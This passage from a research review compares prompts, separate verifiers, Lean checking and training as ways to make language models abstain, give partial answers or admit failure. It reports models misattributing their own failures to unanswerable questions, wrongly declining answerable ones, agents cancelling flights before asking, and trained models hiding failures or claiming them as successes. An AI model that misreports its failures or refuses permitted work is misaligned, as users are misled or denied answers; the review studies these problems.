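The reasons the models gave for abstaining are more worrying. Every question was answerable, but when the models were asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the question was objectively unanswerable, they gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases. A status such as "undetermined" can therefore be a false claim about the problem, and a user who believes it may look for information that the problem already contains.

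Asking a model to review its answer does not reliably correct the balance between answering and abstaining. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the same two sources, but "Unknown" was the correct answer to half of them. When GPT-4o was asked to review its answer, its accuracy rose from 27% to 51% on the unknown questions and fell from 63% to 30% on the true-or-false ones. Four other models gained on the true-or-false questions and lost on the unknown ones. Overall accuracy fell for all five, though only slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old, but asking for a review can evidently make a model more or less cautious without making it more accurate.

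Losses on this scale can be avoided. Most of the models tested lost few correct answers with Handler and colleagues' medical prompt, with Yang and Wang's combined prompt on simpler problems, and with Liu and colleagues' steering method.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports a slight gain on hard mathematics after training on questions with missing premises. But it counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct, so a model that wrongly declined seven times and answered correctly once would get full credit. Someone who asks only once could therefore still lose many correct answers to abstention.

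### When the loss is acceptable

The harm from a lost answer depends on what happens to the problem next. If it goes to a person or a stronger model that can solve it, the user loses some time and money but still gets the answer. If nobody looks at the problem again, the user loses the full value of the answer.

The harm from a false answer varies just as much. An engineer who uses a false answer to build a beam may not discover the mistake until it is expensive to fix, and a mathematician may spend days finding the gap in a long proof. If a program will test every answer automatically, a false one wastes only a little computing time, so there is less reason to discourage attempts. Accepting only formally verified answers is an extreme case of trading correct answers for fewer false ones, since it also withholds correct answers that the model can't prove formally.

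A user can estimate the break-even point by running both prompts on a small sample with known answers and counting the correct answers lost and the false answers removed. If the sample doesn't have a realistic share of flawed problems, the counts need adjusting. The sample also needs to be large enough to measure the false-alarm rate, because even a low rate can matter when nearly every problem is sound.

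### Partial answers, assumptions and questions

A model does not always have to choose between guessing and declining. Liang and colleagues use a problem that defines a positive number x by cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y without giving y. The equation does determine x². Since cos(arctan x) = 1/√(1 + x²), it follows that x²(1 + x²) = 1, and so x² = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A useful reply might be:

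> The result is about 0.618 + y. The problem does not give y. What is its value?

This answer gives everything the statement supports, and a user who knows y can finish with one addition. Asking for x would be a poor clarifying question, because the equation already determines it. A bare "I don't know" would omit the solved part of the problem.

When only a few readings are plausible, the model can answer under each one. For the food example, it could recommend pizza and salad if getting the favourite dish matters most, and sushi and burgers if avoiding the least favourite does. Answering under a single stated assumption is shorter but riskier, because a reader may skip the assumption and a program that extracts only the answer will lose it.

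Models rarely state such assumptions unprompted. Hosseini and colleagues normally counted a response to an undetermined bundle question as correct only if the model abstained. When they also gave credit for stated assumptions, accuracy rose from 3% to 20% for Claude, from 10% to 23% for Gemini and from 17% to 20% for GPT-5.2, and stayed at zero for GPT-OSS-120B. Most definite answers used the highest-ranked item without mentioning that this was a choice.

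The grading prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists making assumptions as a form of abstention, so a grader using it could credit a reply that Hosseini and colleagues normally mark as wrong.

A clarifying question works best when a short reply would settle the matter and someone is there to give it. An unnecessary refusal may end a conversation that an unnecessary question would have lengthened by only one turn. When a batch of problems runs overnight, nobody is there to reply, so a partial or conditional answer is more useful than a question.

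The timing of an agent's question matters too. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a flight, find that no suitable replacement exists, and only then report the problem. Asking before cancelling would have let the traveller keep the original seat. The researchers count a request for clarification as a valid abstention only if the agent has not already taken the action it should have withheld.

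A prompt can ask for these replies directly:

> If the statement leaves something out, give the part of the answer that does not depend on it. Then name the missing detail and ask for it. If nothing is missing, answer without asking.

The final sentence is meant to discourage needless questions. Only a test that includes sound problems could show whether it succeeds.

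## When does a separate verifier or training do better than a prompt?

With a prompt alone, the same model call writes an answer and determines whether to give it. A separate verifier moves that decision to a separate step, and training changes how the model makes it. Both take more resources than adding a few sentences to a prompt, so they are worth using only if they prevent false final answers that the prompt does not.

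### Solving, checking and revising

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, combined a demanding prompt with repeated checks. They designed the pipeline for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition with six problems that require full proofs. One model plays every part, in separate calls:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
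2. It reviews and improves its draft. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning, which matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft.
3. A verifier call checks each step and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete.
4. The model can review the bug report and delete mistaken complaints. This step is optional.
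5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times out of five. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The verifier's prompt forbids it from repairing anything. This should help prevent the failure Naik and colleagues described, in which a checker fills a gap in a proof with its own argument and then passes the proof.

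The solver's prompt requires each reply to open by saying whether the solution is complete or partial, and a partial solution must state what the model has rigorously proved. The prompt also forbids guessing and solutions that only look correct. The opening verdict is a status field with two labels, though neither would fit a flawed problem.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. When MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose its best, they scored only 21% to 38%. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, while the model alone scored 57.7%.

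The prompt alone seems to explain little of this gain. Huang and Yang read a random selection of first drafts, all written under a prompt that demanded rigour and honesty, and found their overall quality "pretty low". That judgement doesn't show how often a weak draft claimed to be complete. They also give no measured error rates for the verifier, only their experience that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes complains about trivial gaps.

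Five verifier passes help most against errors that the verifier catches on some passes and misses on others. Suppose each pass accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, the passes are independent, and solutions are not revised between them. A correct solution then passes all five 59% of the time, and a wrong one 0.03% of the time. If one solution in ten is correct, precision is over 99%. But if 5% of the wrong solutions contain an error that the verifier always misses, precision falls to about 57%. More passes would lower it further, because they would reject more correct solutions without catching those errors.

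How often this happens in practice is uncertain. But *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for open problems whose verifier doesn't see the prover's reasoning. The verifier accepted 17 proofs from 214 candidates, and experts confirmed all 17.

### Certify or decline

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured both the gains from a verifier and the answers it withholds. They tested Theoria, a system that gives an answer only if it can certify the argument behind it. One model call solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a chain of small steps, each supported by a citation, a calculation or a condition from the problem. Judge models check the steps, and the system tries to repair any they reject before certifying the answer or declining. Language models do all of this work, so a certificate is not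 a formal proof.

The main test used 100 GPQA science questions, each run three times with small open-weight models. The solver's first answers were right 56.3% of the time. Theoria certified answers in 35.0% of attempts, and 87.6% of those were right. Per 100 attempts, Theoria cut wrong answers from about 44 to 4 and correct answers from about 56 to 31. Using it is worthwhile if a false answer does at least two thirds as much harm as a correct one does good.

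Voting did about as well as Theoria for the same amount of output. Theoria wrote nearly 45,000 tokens per problem, enough for about eight ordinary attempts, so Gupta and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept the most common one only when enough samples agreed. At 35% coverage, 29 of 35 answers were right, a precision of 82.9%. The estimated difference from Theoria is 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5), so the data do not show which is better. With 30 samples, which used about 1.6 times Theoria's total tokens, voting reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage.

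Voting has a weakness on underspecified problems, though. If a model reads ⊗ as addition every time, all eight samples will agree on 0.

Theoria can decline a problem without any judge having doubted the answer. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 12 attempts crashed and 88 finished. Of those 88, 52 failed before any judge saw them because the system could not build a valid chain of steps. One common fault was putting a fact's label where the answer belonged. On a set of competition problems, 69 of 90 attempts ended in execution errors and only two in a recorded decline. In these runs, a missing answer was usually the result of a software failure rather than a sign of a flawed problem.

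Theoria can also settle a judge's objection by adding a premise to the record, such as a choice of units. Of the answers it certified, 52 of 54 were right without added premises and 40 of 51 with them. The two groups contain different questions, so the premises may not have caused the extra errors. Still, a user would benefit from knowing which certificates depend on an assumption the problem did not state.

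A correct answer can also come with an invalid argument. When an outside model audited the certified arguments without the answer key, it rejected 25 of the 105 even though their answers were right. Between 61% and 68% of the arguments passed, depending on how the researchers combined the auditors' verdicts. Some rejections may be mistakes, since the auditor was given a shortened version of each argument and no human checked its verdicts. An invalid argument does little harm on a multiple-choice question if the chosen option is right, but it matters on an open problem because the proof is the result.

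When the solver is already reliable, certification withholds many answers for a small gain in precision. On problems from MATH 500, where first answers were right at least 93% of the time, precision rose by at most 5 points, and the system withheld 13% to 27% of the answers.

### Cross-examination by a second model

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a simpler arrangement they call prover-verifier deliberation. The prover gives an answer, three to five supporting claims, and a short explanation. The verifier then accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover has to respond. The system gives the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

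The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The counts of correct and wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Calls per question | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet plays both parts in one reply | 1 | 104 | 20 | 83.9% | 63% |
| Haiku 4.5 as verifier | about 3 | 128 | 24 | 84.2% | 77% |
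| Haiku 4.5, at least one challenge required | about 6 | 116 | 13 | 89.9% | 65% |
| Eight samples that all agree | 8 | 130 | 12 | 91.5% | 72% |

This is a rare direct comparison between a prompt and a separate verifier. When Sonnet had to challenge its own answer within one reply, its precision was almost the same as with Haiku's ordinary check, but it withheld more correct answers. The prompt required at least one challenge because Sonnet otherwise always accepted its own answer, so the fairest comparison is with the version in which Haiku also had to challenge. Coverage was similar in these two versions, and the separate verifier let through 13 wrong answers, compared with 20 for the single reply. That reduction would be useful if real, but a difference of seven could easily be chance.

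Unanimous voting gave the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones. Deliberation can still add information, because the two methods make different mistakes. On the 107 questions where all eight samples agreed and Haiku also accepted the answer after a challenge, 96.3% of the answers were right. Using both methods would take about 14 calls per question.

Other pairs of models gave very different results. With GPT-5.4 as prover and GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, precision reached 97.6% at 43% coverage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite, precision was 97.3% at 57% coverage, but 90.7% of the answers the verifier withheld were also right.

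On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet's answers were right less often when Haiku accepted them (15.2%) than when it didn't (about 22%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku accepted claims it knew too little to question. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.0% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

Measuring the gap requires knowing which answers were correct, so this collapse can't be a warning that works without known answers, as they describe it. A user has to test the verifier on solved problems that are as hard as the ones it will check. But that test may not show what happens on flawed or underspecified problems, since these experiments used only questions with answers.

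### What Lean adds and leaves open

Lean rejects an invalid step even if the solver and a model verifier share the mistaken belief behind it. But Huang and Yang chose ordinary language for their pipeline because formal proofs tend to be long and most mathematicians can't read them without training.

Gupta and colleagues propose checking some of their certified arguments in Lean, but they note that the formal statement still has to match the original problem.

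Contradictory problems are especially risky because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. If a translator enters x > 3 and x < 2 as conditions, Lean will accept a proof that x = 7 or that x = 100. Lean could therefore accept a proof of any deflection the model proposed for the contradictory beam problem, even if the translation were faithful. One safeguard is to require an example that satisfies all the conditions before accepting a proof. If the model instead proves that the conditions contradict each other, Lean has confirmed the flaw.

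The translation also matters for an underspecified problem. A translator who defines ⊗ as addition will get a valid proof that the value is 0. If the translator leaves ⊗ as an arbitrary operation, the model can prove that no single number equals the expression for every choice of ⊗. A Lean proof could then support a status of "undetermined", whereas a prompt alone can only produce the model's unchecked claim.

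A user can conclude little from a missing Lean proof, since the model may simply have run out of time.

### Training a model to stop

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* tests whether training can improve on a prompt that already asks for a check. Even before training, the models received a warning that the task might lack information, with an instruction to stop and abstain as soon as they found a gap. The researchers then trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The reward for each reply was

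r = 0.5 + 0.5 × c − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here c is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is zero. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It scores 0.63 if its reasoning runs to 40 sentences in total and 0.92 if it stops after 12.

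On average across the four models, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

Other rewards also increased abstention. The table gives results for the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, leaving out subjective questions and false premises.

| Training reward | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
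|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 69% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness, with a penalty for length | 84% | 64% |
| Correctness, with a penalty for continuing after finding a gap | 77% | 72% |

Rewarding correct abstentions was enough to produce a large gain. On these questions, the efficiency term reduced the gain but avoided the loss of correct answers. That may be better for a user whose problems are mostly sound.

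The researchers also compared one trained model with their own version of Liu and colleagues' steering method, on 1,000 new questions. Steering left correct abstentions at 79%, the same as with the prompt alone, while training raised them to 83%. The steered model wrongly declined 33% of answerable questions, compared with 18% for the trained one. Steering lost very few correct answers in Liu and colleagues' own tests, but that result may not carry over to other models and prompts.

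A further test used a prompt that described the task as very important, asked for detailed reasoning, and told the model to ask for clarification if a question was underspecified. The smaller models trained with the efficiency reward wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions and 134 more on answerable ones. The untrained models wrote 293 and 160 more. The trained models could therefore still reason at greater length when prompted. But the researchers reported only the lengths, so we don't know whether the longer reasoning led to more guesses.

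### Does a prompted admission of failure survive training?

Developers often continue to train models on tasks whose answers a program can score. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how this training affects failure disclosure, the share of wrong attempts in which the model admits it failed. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target.

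In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B never disclosed a failure unless the prompt instructed it to. With the instruction, it disclosed 64.1% of its failures. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning eight times, rewarding only correct solutions and keeping the instruction in place.

| Condition | Failures disclosed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, before reinforcement learning | 0% | 21.5% |
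| Instruction, before reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 28.8% |
| Instruction, after reinforcement learning (eight runs) | 17.3% to 100% | 30.2% to 61.9% |

So the same instruction could lose most of its effect or work perfectly, depending on the training run. A stricter detector that looked for set phrases gave lower rates after training, but the range was similarly wide, from 5.6% to 62.8%.

The researchers examined this variation in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on examples to report failure. Across 20 runs, disclosure ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Average disclosure fell only slightly, from 67.7% to 62.8%. In another test, the researchers changed only how the software grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, and disclosure still ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. A developer could therefore release two versions that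 solve similar shares of problems but disclose failure at very different rates. Small tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread.

Disclosure became more consistent when the researchers penalised the model during training for drifting from its starting behaviour on wrong but properly formatted replies. The standard deviation of disclosure between runs fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 28.1 to 9.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, average disclosure rose from 52% to 84%, and the share of failures that it falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%. The smaller model solved fewer problems with the penalty, while the larger one solved slightly more. Both models had learned from examples how to report, so it is untested whether the penalty would protect reporting that depends on a prompt.

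Developers can also reward disclosure directly. In Feng and colleagues' programming experiments, this could increase or restore reporting as long as the model still reported some failures, but once its replies no longer included any reports, there were none to reward.

Another experiment supports the idea that some models need a place to report failure. After failed attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers inserted the paragraph break that normally comes before a failure report, and disclosure rose from 71% to 83%. Adding a message that a verifier had found the attempt wrong made no reliable further difference. Supplying the first two words of a report increased disclosure by about 14 points beyond the paragraph break. A status field might work similarly by starting the report for the model. But the researchers tested these additions only after failed attempts, so the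 same additions might also lead a model to report failure when its answer is correct.

### Cost, access and updates

| Route | Cost | Access needed | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few sentences, sometimes longer replies | Ability to send prompts | The wording carries over, but its effect may not |
| Model as verifier | About 3 to 29 calls per question in the deliberation tests | Ability to send prompts to one or two models | Users need to retest the pair |
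| Lean as verifier | Translation, proof search and a check of the statement | Lean, and a model or person who can write it | The kernel's check stays the same, but translation and proof search may get better or worse |
| Training | 45 to 648 GPU-hours per model in the efficient-reasoning tests | Model weights or a training service, plus suitable problems | A new model needs new training, and later training may alter the behaviour |

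A separate model verifier is most useful when the solver is often wrong and the verifier is good enough at the subject to find the errors. Voting is worth trying first, at least on questions whose short answers are easy to compare. Proofs are much harder to vote on, so a separate verifier is more likely to be worth using for them.

Training suits an organisation that controls a model and repeatedly sees the same kinds of defect. It is expensive at first, but each reply can then be shorter, whereas a verifier adds an expense to every question. The evidence that training improves on a checking prompt comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain may be smaller in a model that already follows such a prompt well.

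Sedoc and colleagues warn that their results may not hold after a provider updates a model, and users may have no say in when that happens. Users can check whether the results still hold by rerunning a small set of matched sound and flawed problems after each update.
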